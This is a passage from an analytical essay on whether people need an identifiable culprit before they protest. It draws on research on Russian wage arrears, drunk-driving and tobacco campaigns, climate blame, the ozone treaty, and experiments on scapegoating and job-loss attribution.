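In *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (2008), van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears combined 182 results from earlier research on three predictors of collective action: perceived injustice, identification with the group, and efficacy (the belief that the group can change things by acting together). Considered alone, each had a medium-sized effect. By the usual convention, that means a correlation of about 0.3, which would account for roughly 9 percent of the differences in how much people took part or were willing to.

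Feelings about injustice, such as anger or resentment, predicted action better than the opinion that something was unfair. This fits the account of anger above. Van Zomeren and colleagues also distinguished incidental disadvantages, which come from a particular event or decision, such as a rise in tuition fees, from structural ones, such as lasting discrimination against a group. Injustice and efficacy predicted action against incidental disadvantages better than action against structural ones, while identity predicted action against both.

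The meta-analysis only partly supports the argument from the missing opponent. It shows that a sense of injustice contributes to protest, but none of its three predictors measures blame specificity. A person can be furious about unfairly low pay and have no idea whose fault it is. A less serious limitation is that a slow loss of influence fits neither kind of disadvantage. It does not look like an incidental disadvantage, as a law that packs a court does, but a loss that falls on nearly everyone is not like discrimination against one group either.

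A later meta-analysis added moral conviction as a fourth motive and compared studies of actual behavior with those that measured something else, such as intentions. At least three of the four motives correlated less strongly with behavior, though still well above zero, so the literature explains willingness to protest considerably better than actual protest. Moral conviction was the exception, with an average correlation of 0.36 for both types of measure, but only ten of its results concerned behavior, compared with 73 that did not.

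### Unpaid wages in Russia

The most direct study of blame and protest comes from Russia, where millions of people worked for months without pay in the 1990s. Javeline reports in *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003) that at the peak of the crisis, unpaid wages came to about $10 billion and affected about 70 percent of the workforce. In late 1998, workers with overdue wages were owed close to five months' pay on average. Crowley reports in *Comprehending the Weakness of Russia's Unions* that some employers handed out goods instead of wages, including matches, bras, coffins and, in one case, manure.

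RFE/RL's *Why Don't Russians Rebel?* (1999) summarized several years of polling by the United States Information Agency. Only 7 percent of Russians recalled ever joining a political rally or demonstration, and 4 percent had gone on strike.

Javeline thought this was partly because the causes were so hard to untangle. Some factories could not pay their workers because the government had not paid for goods it had received. The government was short of money partly because factories had not paid their taxes. Regional authorities, foreign lenders and the president's advisers could all plausibly be at fault too, and some people blamed the Russian public itself.

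This uncertainty makes protesting harder and riskier. A worker cannot judge the risks and rewards of protesting without knowing whom she would be protesting against. The federal government might punish her. A sympathetic local council might not, but it might have nothing to give her. If she cannot choose between them, she has to investigate each or join a protest whose purpose is unclear. She is also more likely to spend her time on the wrong target. A worker who has settled on one target has one set of risks to weigh and can imagine the protest ending.

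*The Role of Blame in Collective Action* (Javeline, 2003) tested this account with a national survey of 2,026 Russian adults, carried out in 1998 at the height of the wage crisis. Javeline compared people who held specific agents responsible for causing or solving the problem with people who spread the blame widely or did not know whom to blame. Most Russians were in the second group. The minority who blamed specific agents had taken part in more strikes, demonstrations and other protests over unpaid wages.

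This held whether they named a culprit or a problem-solver, so the argument from the missing opponent works only if both are missing.

Organizers also made a difference, especially to people whose blame was vague. Javeline also argues that people who assign blame specifically are easier to mobilize. These claims can both be true if those people are already close to protesting, so that an organizer adds little. In the invented town, suppose that 200 people blame the governor and the other 800 have no idea whom to blame. The 200 have already chosen their target, so nearly all of the organizer's gains will come from the 800. Organizers seem able to remedy vague blame sometimes, though in Russia they seldom tried. RFE/RL noted that only 6 percent of employed Russians said a Communist Party member had asked them to join a protest.

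Javeline expected complicated grievances to provoke less protest than simple ones. She also expected that, for any given grievance, people who blamed specific agents would protest more. She tested only the second expectation. The argument that people protest less when a harm has no visible opponent compares two different harms, so it relies on the first expectation, which she did not test.

### Dependent workers, weak unions and striking teachers

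Other scholars gave different reasons why few Russians protested. One was that workers depended on their employers for housing, child care and medical treatment, and could not risk losing them. Javeline replied that independent workers would be more likely to leave for another job than to protest. This does not fully rule out the explanation, since fear of losing an apartment could still keep a dependent worker from protesting. But hardship evidently did not simply silence people. The polling that RFE/RL described found that people who had gone unpaid for long periods and had no other support were far more likely to protest. *Wage Arrears and Protest Behavior* (Mosley and Mussurov, 2013) also found that economic and welfare factors were related to the likelihood of protest, using a different Russian survey from the 1998 financial crisis.

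Weak unions are a stronger rival explanation. The main federation, the FNPR, had inherited holiday resorts and other valuable property from the Soviet unions, and the government could threaten to take this property away. Within factories, managers often belonged to the same union as their workers, and union officials spent much of their time handing out resort vouchers and summer camp places. In a 1995 survey of industrial enterprises cited by Crowley, 32 percent of employees thought the director defended their interests, and only 10 percent thought the union did. Three years later, the figures were 12 percent for the director and 21 percent for the union.

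These figures suggest that weak unions helped keep blame vague. Workers who saw the director as their protector were unlikely to blame him for their missing wages, and the union gave them little reason to reconsider. Javeline similarly faulted the unions and other organizations for never explaining what had caused the arrears and how they could end.

Crowley was not persuaded that blame was the main difficulty. He pointed out that unions were weak across Eastern Europe, including in countries where people complained about unemployment and low wages. He found difficulty in assigning blame a less convincing explanation there, because those problems are more familiar. But a familiar problem can still be hard to blame on anyone, as inflation shows. His comparison also concerns why unions were weak throughout the region, while Javeline's survey concerns which Russians protested. Weak unions could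 have kept protest low overall even if people who assigned blame specifically made up a large share of those who protested.

The pattern of strikes can be interpreted in several ways. Between 1992 and 1999, 91 percent of Russian strikes took place in education. That figure exaggerates the difference because schools are small workplaces, but teachers and other education workers still made up 56 percent of all strikers. In an average year, 217 of every thousand teachers went on strike, compared with 61 of every thousand workers in mining and manufacturing. Teachers have little economic leverage, since closing a school does not disrupt a city the way a power cut does, and they won few concessions. Javeline therefore used their strikes as evidence against the view that people strike when they expect to win.

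Teachers were paid from the state budget, so they had a fairly obvious target. Crowley suggested that some workers in privatized firms may not have known whom to strike against. But he also cited accounts in which school and mine managers, along with local officials, quietly supported strikes to get money out of Moscow. Teachers may have protested more because they knew whom to blame, because their bosses did not mind, or both. The first explanation fits the factory workers less well, since they rarely went on strike even though an identifiable employer owed them money.

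The FNPR's own demonstrations provide a small test of whether naming an opponent strengthens protest. For its national day of protest in March 1997, the federation made no political demands and called only for "a change in the course of reforms". In October 1998 it demanded the resignation of President Boris Yeltsin. Although the protest now had a named opponent and the collapse of the ruble had just sharply reduced real wages, it was weaker than earlier ones. Yeltsin was already extremely unpopular, so people probably learned nothing new from the slogan, and it could not make them trust the FNPR.

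### Whether blame comes before protest

Javeline surveyed respondents only once, so it is hard to know whether blame led to protest or the reverse. A teacher might join a strike because everyone else at her school has joined, hear speeches about the governor there, and blame him when an interviewer calls the following month. Her answers would look the same as those of a colleague who blamed the governor first and then went on strike.

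Javeline addresses this problem in a section of her book on how protest influences blame. One of her results also limits how much the reverse explanation can account for. If protesting always taught people whom to blame, almost no one who had protested would still be vague about it. But organizers had a marked effect on participation among people who were still vague about whom to blame when interviewed, so some of them must have protested without identifying a clear culprit.

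Another possibility is that a third factor produces both blame and protest. People who follow politics closely are more likely to have an opinion about who is at fault, and they protest more. According to RFE/RL, Russians with "a great deal" of interest in politics were almost eight times as likely to join strikes or protests as those with none. By comparison, having a trade union at work a little more than doubled the likelihood. In the same polling, people who thought they knew "who is to blame" were far more likely to protest, but this is not really independent confirmation, because the Information Agency also made the collection of Javeline's data possible. Javeline tested interest in politics along with other rival explanations and judged the relationship between blame and protest to be robust. Statistical controls like these make a common cause less likely but cannot establish whether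 blame or protest came first.

Short of an experiment, the best evidence would come from a survey that questioned the same people before and after a wave of protest.

### Two Russian minorities

Commercio (2009), in *Emotion and Blame in Collective Action*, compared grievances in a way that Javeline had not tested. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russians in Kyrgyzstan and Latvia became minorities in new states that favored the majority population. Commercio interviewed Russians in the two capitals, Bishkek and Riga, and found widespread resentment in both. In Bishkek, 80.5 percent of the answers about how the Soviet collapse had affected Russians concerned informal discrimination in hiring and promotion, and none concerned discriminatory policies. In Riga, 58 percent of the answers concerned discriminatory policies and 33 percent concerned informal practices.

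In Kyrgyzstan, the harm resulted from many separate decisions by managers who preferred to hire other Kyrgyz. A Russian who lost a promotion could blame her boss, but Russians as a group could not identify any person or agency behind the practice. Russian organizations avoided confrontation and worked with the government, which had helped set up a Slavic university and made Russian an official language. In Latvia, by contrast, the government had passed laws on citizenship, language and education that Russians considered unjust. Russian organizations there accused the government of "apartheid" and tried to politicize their members. A plan to require minority schools to teach 60 percent of classroom hours in Latvian set off large protests between May 2003 and September 2004.

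The contrast resembles the one between a packed court and an automated country, and it supports the idea that people resist a harm less when it comes from many private decisions. But the two cases also differ in that the Kyrgyz government had made concessions, while the Latvian government had mostly imposed restrictions. Russians in Kyrgyzstan may have stayed on good terms with their government because it treated them better, not because they lacked a target. Commercio did not measure whether grievances were more intense in Latvia. She acknowledged that this could explain the difference, but argued that barriers to people's careers would cause intense grievances in either country.

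Emigration could also have made a difference. Between 1989 and 1999 the Russian population fell by 34 percent in Kyrgyzstan and 22 percent in Latvia. Commercio showed that the Russians who stayed in Kyrgyzstan were still unhappy, but those most inclined to protest may have been among the first to leave.

Having an opponent also doesn't explain when the protests in Latvia began and ended. Russians there had blamed the government for years, but they came out in such numbers only when the school reform was approaching. Commercio found that they were angry but also afraid of losing their language, and that the first big demonstration gave them hope because the police left it alone and the press covered it. The protests died down shortly after the reform took effect. The government was as easy to blame as before, but people no longer believed they could change its mind.

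## Movements against harms that had no obvious culprit

If people need someone to blame before they will protest, campaigns that accuse nobody should be rare or weak. Consensus movements seem to offer a direct test. They have goals that nearly everyone endorses and face little or no organized opposition, as with campaigns to fund cancer research.

### Help from the police chief

The sociologists John McCarthy and Mark Wolfson argued in 1992 that movements against harms with no obvious culprit have a large practical advantage, because existing institutions will help them. Campaigners on abortion or against a war usually have to build their own network of offices, meeting places and donors, since many schools and officials will not take sides. Helping a woman who wants fewer deaths on the roads risks offending no one, so she can speak at a church and a school in the same week. The police chief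 gives her his accident figures, the local paper prints them, and a state agency may pay for her leaflets.

Schwartz and Paul (1992) argued in *Resource Mobilization Versus the Mobilization of People* that consensus movements "cannot be instruments of social change". A group that gets its money and publicity from institutions has little need to recruit large numbers of people, and supporters with no opponent have little reason to give up their time. Those institutions may also withdraw their support as soon as the group asks for something controversial. John Lofland had made a similar criticism in 1989 of Americans who paired their towns with Soviet ones. He called this "derailed dissent" because people alarmed about nuclear war put their energy into friendly exchanges instead of challenging the policies that alarmed them.

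Both sides could be right about the same movement, because McCarthy and Wolfson were explaining how it gets resources, while the critics were asking how many people it can get to act, and on what.

### The killer drunk

Much of this debate has concerned the American campaign against drunk driving. In *How Americans Learned to Condemn Drunk Driving*, Lerner recounts that researchers had described drunk driving as a major public health problem that the country was ignoring. People began to pay attention only when victims told their stories in public. Doris Aiken, a journalist in upstate New York, founded Remove Intoxicated Drivers in 1978 after a drunk driver killed two local teenagers. Two years later, Candy Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California after a repeat offender killed her 13-year-old daughter.

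Institutions helped, as McCarthy and Wolfson would predict. A 1983 Gallup poll found that 84 percent of Americans had heard of MADD. The next year Congress voted to withhold highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. Lerner points out that the cause appealed to both left and right because it borrowed methods from the civil rights and antiwar movements and fit the Reagan administration's interest in crime and victims' rights. Hornig (2005), in *Driving Under the Inference*, suggested that the cause was the only political issue of the day with just one side.

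The campaign against drunk driving achieved more than The New York Review of Books expected in its early years. The magazine reported an eleven-day candlelight vigil in the lobby of the New York State Assembly, but doubted that the crusade would stop drunk driving any better than Prohibition had stopped drinking. *A Plea to End Drunk Driving This Holiday Season*, published by Common Dreams, credits MADD and similar groups with helping to cut drunk driving deaths in half, though progress stalled after 2010 and has slipped since 2019. Safer cars and wider use of seat belts also saved lives, so the campaign was not responsible for the whole decline. But it changed laws and probably habits, and Schwartz and Paul's subtitle implies that it could not have done that much.

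However, this movement probably did have an opponent, the drunk driver. MADD was originally called Mothers Against Drunk *Drivers*. Gusfield saw the "killer drunk" as a creation of public law. One reviewer of his book *The Culture of Public Problems* remarked that everyone knew plenty of drunk drivers who never crashed or got caught, and that the offense rarely carried any stigma. Campaigners had to make something that many respectable people did seem like something only a dangerous person would do. Low (2004) found that newspaper coverage of the issue increased significantly between 1981 and 1990, and that reporters came to portray the drunk driver as somewhat more deviant. Journalists told Low that MADD's story was very attractive to them, but MADD only partly succeeded in getting them to adopt its language.

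The drunk driver therefore meets both conditions for an opponent. Bereaved parents could name the man responsible, and a campaign could act against him by demanding longer sentences. The movement faced no organized resistance, because drunk drivers do not form associations to defend their interests. Its success is evidently possible without such resistance, but is no evidence that a campaign can do well when there is nobody to blame.

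The sociologist Craig Reinarman argued in *Social Construction of an Alcohol Problem* (1988) that MADD's focus on individual offenders suited the politics of the time but drew attention away from the companies that sold the alcohol. If MADD had made brewers its main target, it would soon have faced an organized opponent and perhaps lost some of its allies.

### Kittens and the climate

Climate change is a harder test because its causes are far more diffuse. In a 2006 newspaper article, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that it provoked so little alarm partly because nobody causes it on purpose. People worry more about anthrax, which a terrorist might send through the mail, than about influenza, which kills vastly more people. Gilbert also argued that people don't find emitting carbon dioxide indecent or disgusting. He wrote that if gay sex or eating kittens caused climate change, "millions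 of protesters would be massing in the streets" (quoted in Jamieson 2015, *Responsibility and Climate Change*).

Of the two reasons, Gilbert's kitten example illustrates only disgust. If a hundred million people each ate one kitten a year and the climate warmed as a result, the harm would be as diffuse as it is now, with no ringleader and no plot, but people would be furious. The example therefore suggests that a harm with many small contributors can still provoke outrage if each contribution looks shameful in itself.

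In a 2012 article on climate change and moral judgment, Ezra Markowitz and Azim Shariff listed six obstacles to a strong moral reaction. The first is that people judge unintended harms much less harshly than intended ones. The others are that the problem is abstract, that people who feel accused defend themselves, that uncertainty encourages wishful thinking, that the issue divides people along political lines, and that most victims live far away or in the future. Only the first depends directly on the lack of a culprit, so public indifference to climate change, where it exists, is weak evidence that people fail to act because there is no culprit.

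### Jack and Jill

The philosopher Dale Jamieson reached a similar conclusion about blame by a different route. In 1992 he wrote that conventional morality "would have trouble finding anyone to blame" for climate change, a remark that Vogel (2015), in *Responsibility in the Commons*, takes as a starting point. Jamieson, in *Climate Change, Responsibility, and Justice*, later illustrated the difficulty with a series of cases about a bicycle:

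1. Jack intentionally steals Jill's bicycle.
2. Jack is one of a group of strangers who each, independently, take one part of Jill's bicycle until nothing is left.
3. Jack takes one part from each of a large number of bicycles, one of which is Jill's.
4. Jack orders a used bicycle. This starts a chain of events that ends with Jill, on another continent, losing hers.
5. Jack lives many centuries before Jill and uses up a material that bicycle makers need, so Jill can never have one.
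6. Jack and many strangers, acting independently, start a chain of events that leaves many future people in another part of the world unable to have bicycles.

In the first of a series of cases described by Jamieson, Jack steals a bicycle and everyone blames him. In the last, some people have still harmed others, but it is hard to identify who caused the harm, who suffered it or how one led to the other, so it is hard to say who is to blame. Jamieson thinks climate change resembles the last case, except that the harm is much worse than going without a bicycle.

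The cases weaken blame to different degrees. When strangers strip Jill's bicycle for parts, each of them is a thief, and if a witness photographed them, Jill would have many people to be angry with. Jack can be blamed in the same way when he takes a bell from one bicycle and a pedal from another. Blame drops sharply when Jack orders a used bicycle, because from that case on he does something ordinary and has no idea that it will hurt anyone. Judging by this series, blame may survive fairly well when a harm is divided into small pieces, and fade mostly when the contributors are innocent or ignorant.

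Opponents of slavery in Britain tried to take the excuse of ignorance away from people who bought sugar. In a 1791 pamphlet that Jamieson quotes, William Fox told readers they might consider themselves to be eating two ounces of human flesh with every pound of West Indian sugar. The abolitionist Thomas Clarkson estimated that about 300,000 people gave up sugar. They were acting against a distant harm to which each had contributed very little, and they were moved largely by an accusation against themselves.

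Jamieson's story also has no bicycle dealer. If a dealer had known for years where his stock came from and had paid for advertisements denying it, Jill would have an opponent even if every customer were blameless.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, disputes that blame fails. According to Kingston's summary, Gardiner considers climate change a clear case of ethical responsibility and thinks the problem is that institutions have failed to respond to it. On this view, the public does not need a new concept of blame because it can already direct its complaints to governments.

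Recent protests fit Gardiner's view fairly well. Jamieson wrote that climate change has "no specific enemy", but also that virtually every country has an influential movement for cutting its emissions. Organizers estimated that four million people joined the school climate strikes on a single day in September 2019. A movement this large is evidence against the strongest version of the claim that people need a culprit. It is consistent with the version that Javeline's Russian survey supports, in which a problem-solver is enough, because the strikers directed many of their demands at governments.

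### From the smoker to the company

Campaigners have also looked for a seller to blame, most famously in the case of tobacco. For decades a smoker's cancer seemed to result from the smoker's own choice, particularly after American cigarette packs began carrying warnings in 1966. Rose Cipollone of New Jersey sued three companies in 1983 and died the next year. In 1988 a jury decided that one of them, Liggett, should have warned her before the labels appeared, but it also found her 80 percent responsible for her illness. The jury awarded her husband $400,000, but an appeals court threw out the award. The family eventually dropped the case, and by then the industry had still not paid damages to any smoker.

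In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers were printing extracts from the internal papers of one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. Its chief lawyer had written in 1963 that the firm was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". Smokers had still chosen to smoke, but companies now appeared to have withheld facts that smokers needed to choose freely.

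Mississippi sued the tobacco companies in May 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating poor patients with smoking-related diseases. A jury could not blame the plaintiff in such a case, because the taxpayers who bore the cost had not chosen to smoke. Other states followed, and in 1998, 46 of them reached a settlement in which the companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and open many of their files. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired to deceive the public.

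The search for a culprit explains only part of the decline in smoking. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 42 percent in 1965 to about 25 percent in 1990, before anyone outside the tobacco companies had read their internal papers. Blame also led more to lawsuits than to protests. An attorney general can sue on behalf of millions of people who take no action themselves, so tobacco is better evidence that having an opponent helps institutions act than that it leads citizens to protest.

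### Ninety producers

The oil companies Chevron and BP described climate change as the sum of many people's habits, which is accurate but incomplete. *Guilt and Shame in U.S. Climate Change Communication* (Jacquet, 2017) begins with advertisements that Chevron placed around public transit stops in Washington in October 2008. They showed friendly faces beside promises to unplug appliances and save energy. A few years earlier, BP had popularized the idea of a personal "carbon footprint".

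In 2014 the researcher Richard Heede divided up the same emissions by producer. He used production records to calculate how much carbon dioxide and methane had come from the coal, oil, gas and cement that each large producer had sold. Ninety producers accounted for 63 percent of emissions between 1854 and 2010. According to Jamieson, 50 were investor-owned, 31 were mainly state-owned and nine were government-run industries. Chevron and ExxonMobil topped the list. The Carbon Majors database continues this work, and its 2025 update attributed half of the world's fossil-fuel and cement emissions in 2023 to 36 companies.

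Heede assigned already known emissions to the companies whose products gave rise to them. Most of each company's total comes from customers burning what it sold, so the same ton of carbon dioxide could also be counted against a driver, a carmaker or a country. The list therefore cannot settle who deserves the blame, but it gave campaigns a set of names short enough to use, at a point in the supply chain where a few hundred executives and ministers, rather than billions of customers, make the decisions. Jamieson, who defines responsibility here by an agent's ability to reduce a harm without unreasonable burden, thought firms had until then escaped serious attention.

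Reporters revealed in 2015 that Exxon's scientists had studied global warming from the late 1970s, and activists took up the story under the slogan "Exxon Knew". The Prindle Institute describes the company as having moved from discussing the threat openly to spreading doubt about it. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and colleagues reported that between 63 and 83 percent of the Exxon scientists' projections had been accurate. In Stone's terms, this evidence moved the company's part in the harm from inadvertent toward intentional. It also gave drivers something to be angry about that did not implicate them, since they had burned the gasoline but had not funded the misinformation.

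Finally, campaigners needed an authority that could impose a remedy. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer in the Peruvian Andes, lives below a lake that a melting glacier is filling. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47 percent of the cost of protecting his town from a flood, matching RWE's share of emissions by Heede's count. A German appeals court dismissed his claim in May 2025 because it found the danger to his house too small, but it accepted that large emitters could in principle be liable for harm of this kind.

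In New Zealand, Mike Smith, a Māori climate activist, is suing the dairy company Fonterra and other large emitters. Garden Court Chambers' *Material contribution* explains that he wants judges to treat each emitter as a cause of the damage, even if the damage would have happened without that emitter. The companies reply that liability makes no sense when everyone both contributes to the harm and suffers from it. In 2024, the country's Supreme Court ruled that Smith's claim could proceed to trial, but it did not decide whether he was right.

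Deneys' *Climate Change Litigation* (2026), a law firm's digest, collects cases from every continent and describes courts as increasingly willing to hold governments and companies to account. The "Exxon Knew" campaign has been less successful than the one against tobacco. In 2019, a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of misleading its investors about the costs of climate regulation. Legislators can also block such claims. Researchers at LSE have criticized a bill that would shield companies from liability. Its supporters make what is also the defendants' best argument, that climate damage has too many causes for courts to assign responsibility.

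The Breakthrough Institute's *There Are No Villains in Climate Change* objects that the anti-corporate approach misdescribes the problem. The objection has some force, because if ExxonMobil closed tomorrow, its customers would buy most of their fuel from someone else, and many of the biggest producers on the Carbon Majors list belong to governments that no American campaign can sue or embarrass. But a company can be at fault for deceiving people about a harm even if the harm would have continued without it. Slogans rarely separate the accusation that Exxon lied, which can be true, from the claim that Exxon caused climate change, which is badly misleading.

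### Experiments with villains

This evidence does not establish that villains make people more willing to act, because campaigns that name a villain differ in many other ways from those that do not. Experiments can better isolate the effect of naming one, but few have tested exactly that.

Jones (2013), in *Cultural Characters and Climate Change*, gave roughly 1,500 Americans either a list of facts about climate change or one of three stories. Each story had a hero with a solution and villains who opposed it. The characters were political organizations such as the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, rather than polluters. People who read a story liked its hero more and its villains less than people who read the facts did. The story that favored renewable energy raised support for it by about 0.4 points on an 11-point scale, but the story that favored nuclear power produced no clear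 gain in support for nuclear power.

Jones then tested whether readers' feelings about the characters predicted their opinions. For each additional point of liking for the hero, readers rated the threat to themselves 0.2 to 0.4 points higher. Feelings about the villains predicted opinions only occasionally, and sometimes in an unexpected direction. In one story, readers who liked the villainous environmental group were more worried about climate change. Jones assigned the stories at random but could not assign readers' feelings, so this may be because environmentalists worry more to begin with. Every story also contained a villain, so the experiment cannot show how readers would have responded without one.

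Villains had more effect in a later experiment on fracking, though only indirectly. *Fracking Bad Guys* (Zanocco, Song and Jones, 2018) tested similar stories on 1,145 people in Oregon and Arkansas and found no direct effect on their policy preferences. The stories did change how people reacted to the villains, and those reactions were related to their views on regulation. An indirect effect without an overall one is weak evidence that villains would help a campaign, which needs to change overall support for a policy.

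An experiment on plastic waste compared messages that blamed consumers with messages that blamed manufacturers. Among its 113 participants, those who read that consumers were to blame were less willing to support rules holding consumers accountable. Support for regulating manufacturers did not differ significantly between the groups. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest difference, but the results show no sign of a large one.

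Blaming everyone can mobilize people better than theories of blame would suggest. Nick Obradovich and Scott Guenther asked people to write about how they personally caused climate change, how people cause it collectively, or their daily routine. Each participant then had a chance to win $100 and decided how much of it to give to an environmental cause. *Collective responsibility amplifies mitigation behaviors* (2016) reports that writing about collective causes increased donations by about 7 percent among members of environmental groups and by far more among the general public. Lab Manager's *How to Talk About Climate Change So People Will Act* puts the increase among the general public at 50 percent, based on 304 people recruited online; the environmental group sample was 1,215 members of the Audubon Society. Writing about one's own emissions made hardly any difference.

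That result bears on the common worry that people who blame a company will feel free to do nothing themselves. The participants who spread responsibility beyond themselves gave more. But blaming "all of us" is different from blaming a villain, and donating anonymously from money one has not yet won is very different from protesting.

A story may mobilize people without a villain if it gives them someone to follow. In *Stories of intentional action mobilise climate policy support and action intentions*, participants who read about a person who deliberately acted to protect the climate scored 3.76 on a seven-point scale of willingness to join collective action, compared with 3.38 in the control group, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Those who read about a person who helped the climate by accident scored 3.39. Donations, the only measure that cost participants anything,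 barely changed.

Arousing anger has risks. The Society Pages' *Who's to Blame for Climate Change?* (2025) describes an experiment in which Viktoria Spaiser and colleagues showed British participants either a neutral scientific video or an activist group's film about Welsh villages that the sea may make uninhabitable. Overall, the film made people angrier and more willing to act. Among participants with authoritarian attitudes, it instead strengthened those attitudes, including support for harsher punishment of criminals. The researchers suspect that these viewers directed their anger at people who do not conform rather than at people in power. The experiment did not test naming a villain, but it suggests that if campaigners arouse anger without directing it, some of their audience will choose their own target.

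### The ozone layer

Some diffuse harms have ended without much anger. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Hundreds of millions of people contributed by using spray deodorant or refrigerators. Many Americans stopped buying aerosols, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but world production recovered as other uses grew.

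In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out and provided money for poorer countries to take part. Every country has since ratified the agreement, and in 2023 a United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040.

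A small number of scientists, diplomats and officials did most of the work to secure international limits on CFCs, without a mass movement against an enemy. Environmental groups had sued and lobbied, and consumers had shown that they would switch products. Regulators had only a few producers to deal with and did not need to persuade refrigerator owners. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. It fought regulation for years, then came out in favor of international limits in 1986, when it expected to be able to sell substitutes, and promised in 1988 to stop making CFCs.

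The agreement shows that a harm can end even when public mobilization is weak, if a few decision-makers control its source and can change course cheaply. Fossil fuels partly meet the first condition, as Heede's list suggests, but not the second. Jamieson calls the disruption of the carbon cycle "intrinsic to the existing global economy". CFC production, by contrast, was a minor branch of the chemical industry, and most people who replaced a refrigerator in the 1990s never noticed that the gas inside it had changed.

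## When blame falls on the wrong target

Most people never had to ask who was damaging the ozone layer, but when nobody seems to be fixing a harm, they may look for a culprit themselves and choose the wrong one. As the plague spread across Europe in 1348 and 1349, townspeople who didn't know its cause accused Jews of poisoning the wells and murdered thousands of them. This was an extreme case of misattribution, in which people blame an agent that contributed little to a harm and overlook larger causes. Misattribution complicates the argument from the missing opponent, because a harm without a visible culprit may still provoke plenty of anger.

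### Filling in a missing agent

The psychologists Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz proposed in 2012 that people understand wrongdoing through a template with two roles, an agent who does harm and a victim who suffers it. When people see only one, they tend to fill in the other, so someone who sees suffering tends to look for an agent behind it. The psychologists called this dyadic completion.

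Gray and Daniel Wegner had tested part of this idea in *Blaming God for Our Pain* (2010). Participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water rose. In some versions the flood ruined their lunch, and in others it drowned them. Some versions also said that a dam worker had caused the flood. Participants held God most responsible when the family died and the story gave no human culprit. Gray and Wegner also found that belief in God was stronger in American states where people suffered more from problems such as disease and crime.

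The comparison of states is weak evidence, since the most religious states also differ from the others in their history. The flood story is better evidence, because Gray and Wegner varied the deaths and the dam worker separately. But they asked specifically about God, so participants did not have to name a culprit themselves. No campaign can act against God, and dyadic completion matters for protest only if people blame someone a campaign can act against, such as a minority, a company or a government.

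### Enemies and the sense of control

Daniel Sullivan, Mark Landau and Zachary Rothschild suggested that people might blame the wrong target because danger that could come from anywhere is frightening, while a single powerful enemy at least gives them something to watch. In a 2010 paper, they tested whether people who feel less in control attribute more power to their enemies. Shortly before the 2008 presidential election, they reminded some participants how little control they had over everyday hazards. These participants were more inclined to believe that the candidate they opposed was plotting to steal the election. In another experiment, people whose sense of control was under threat felt more in control, and saw less risk around them, after thinking about an enemy whose power was unclear.

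Two years later, the same researchers and Lucas Keefer studied scapegoating, which they defined as giving a person or group too much of the blame for a bad outcome. Some participants read that the way people like them lived had caused environmental destruction, and others read that its causes were unknown. Both versions led people to blame oil companies more. The first seemed to do so by making people feel guilty, and the second by making them feel less in control.

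A diffuse harm can produce both feelings at once, as it might for the translator who accepted lower rates and could not say who had halved her fees. The experiment showed people exaggerating the role of a real contributor rather than inventing one, since oil companies do contribute to environmental damage.

Later tests of the underlying theory have been discouraging. Aaron Kay's early experiments suggested that people who feel powerless believe more strongly in a controlling God. When he, Suzanne Hoogeveen and others tried to repeat the finding in a preregistered study in the United States and the Netherlands, they found no such effect. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Ana Stojanov and Jamin Halberstadt found no reliable overall evidence that threatening people's sense of control makes them believe in conspiracies. Neither project repeated the enemy experiments exactly, but both cast doubt on the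 idea that powerlessness drives people to find someone to blame.

### A plant closure with six explanations

Job loss allows a better test of misattribution, because economists have a rough idea of what causes it. According to one estimate, competition from China accounted for about 10 percent of the manufacturing jobs that the United States lost in the 2000s, or nearly 20 percent counting indirect effects. Technology and changes in domestic demand mattered much more, but politicians talked mostly about trade. By April 2020, Donald Trump had used the words "trade" or "tariff" in at least 528 tweets and "automation", "robot" or "technology" in 29.

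Most research on whom people blame for lost jobs predates the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. In these studies, "automation" often means machines that replace factory workers. The studies show how people reacted to an earlier kind of technological change. Polls from 2025 and 2026 are a better guide to what people think of AI.

*Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection* (Di Tella and Rodrik, 2020) reports a survey from the summer of 2018 in which Americans read a mock newspaper story about a garment plant. In six versions, the plant faced closure, with 900 jobs at risk, and an employee described the "devastating consequences" for the workers. These versions differed only in the cause of the closure. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no mention of job losses. The study excluded people who rushed through the survey or admitted to not paying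 attention, which left 5,685 responses.

Participants then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give financial help to workers who lose their jobs, or restrict garment imports. In the control group, 68 percent chose financial help.

| Cause of the closure | Share who wanted to restrict imports |
|---|---|
| None (control group) | 10% |
| Bad management | 12% |
| New technology or falling demand (two versions) | 16–17% |
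| Outsourcing to France | 25% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 31% |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia, with a mention of labor abuses | 30% |

Changing the country from France to Cambodia raised support for import restrictions by about six percentage points, although the job losses were identical. The stories about outsourcing also reduced support for financial help.

Di Tella and Rodrik did not offer the option of limiting automation, so a participant who wanted to save the jobs, not just compensate the workers, could only choose a tariff. The rise in support for import restrictions after the technology story may therefore not be misdirected blame, even though a tariff would not remove new machines from a plant. The reaction also depended on politics. The stories about technology and falling demand raised support for import restrictions by 8 and 13 points among firm Trump supporters, but had almost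 no effect on firm supporters of Hillary Clinton.

By contrast, the story that blamed the plant's managers barely changed support for import restrictions, and it was the only version that clearly raised support for financial help. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that participants did not want to reward the managers with a tariff, which helps employers as well as employees.

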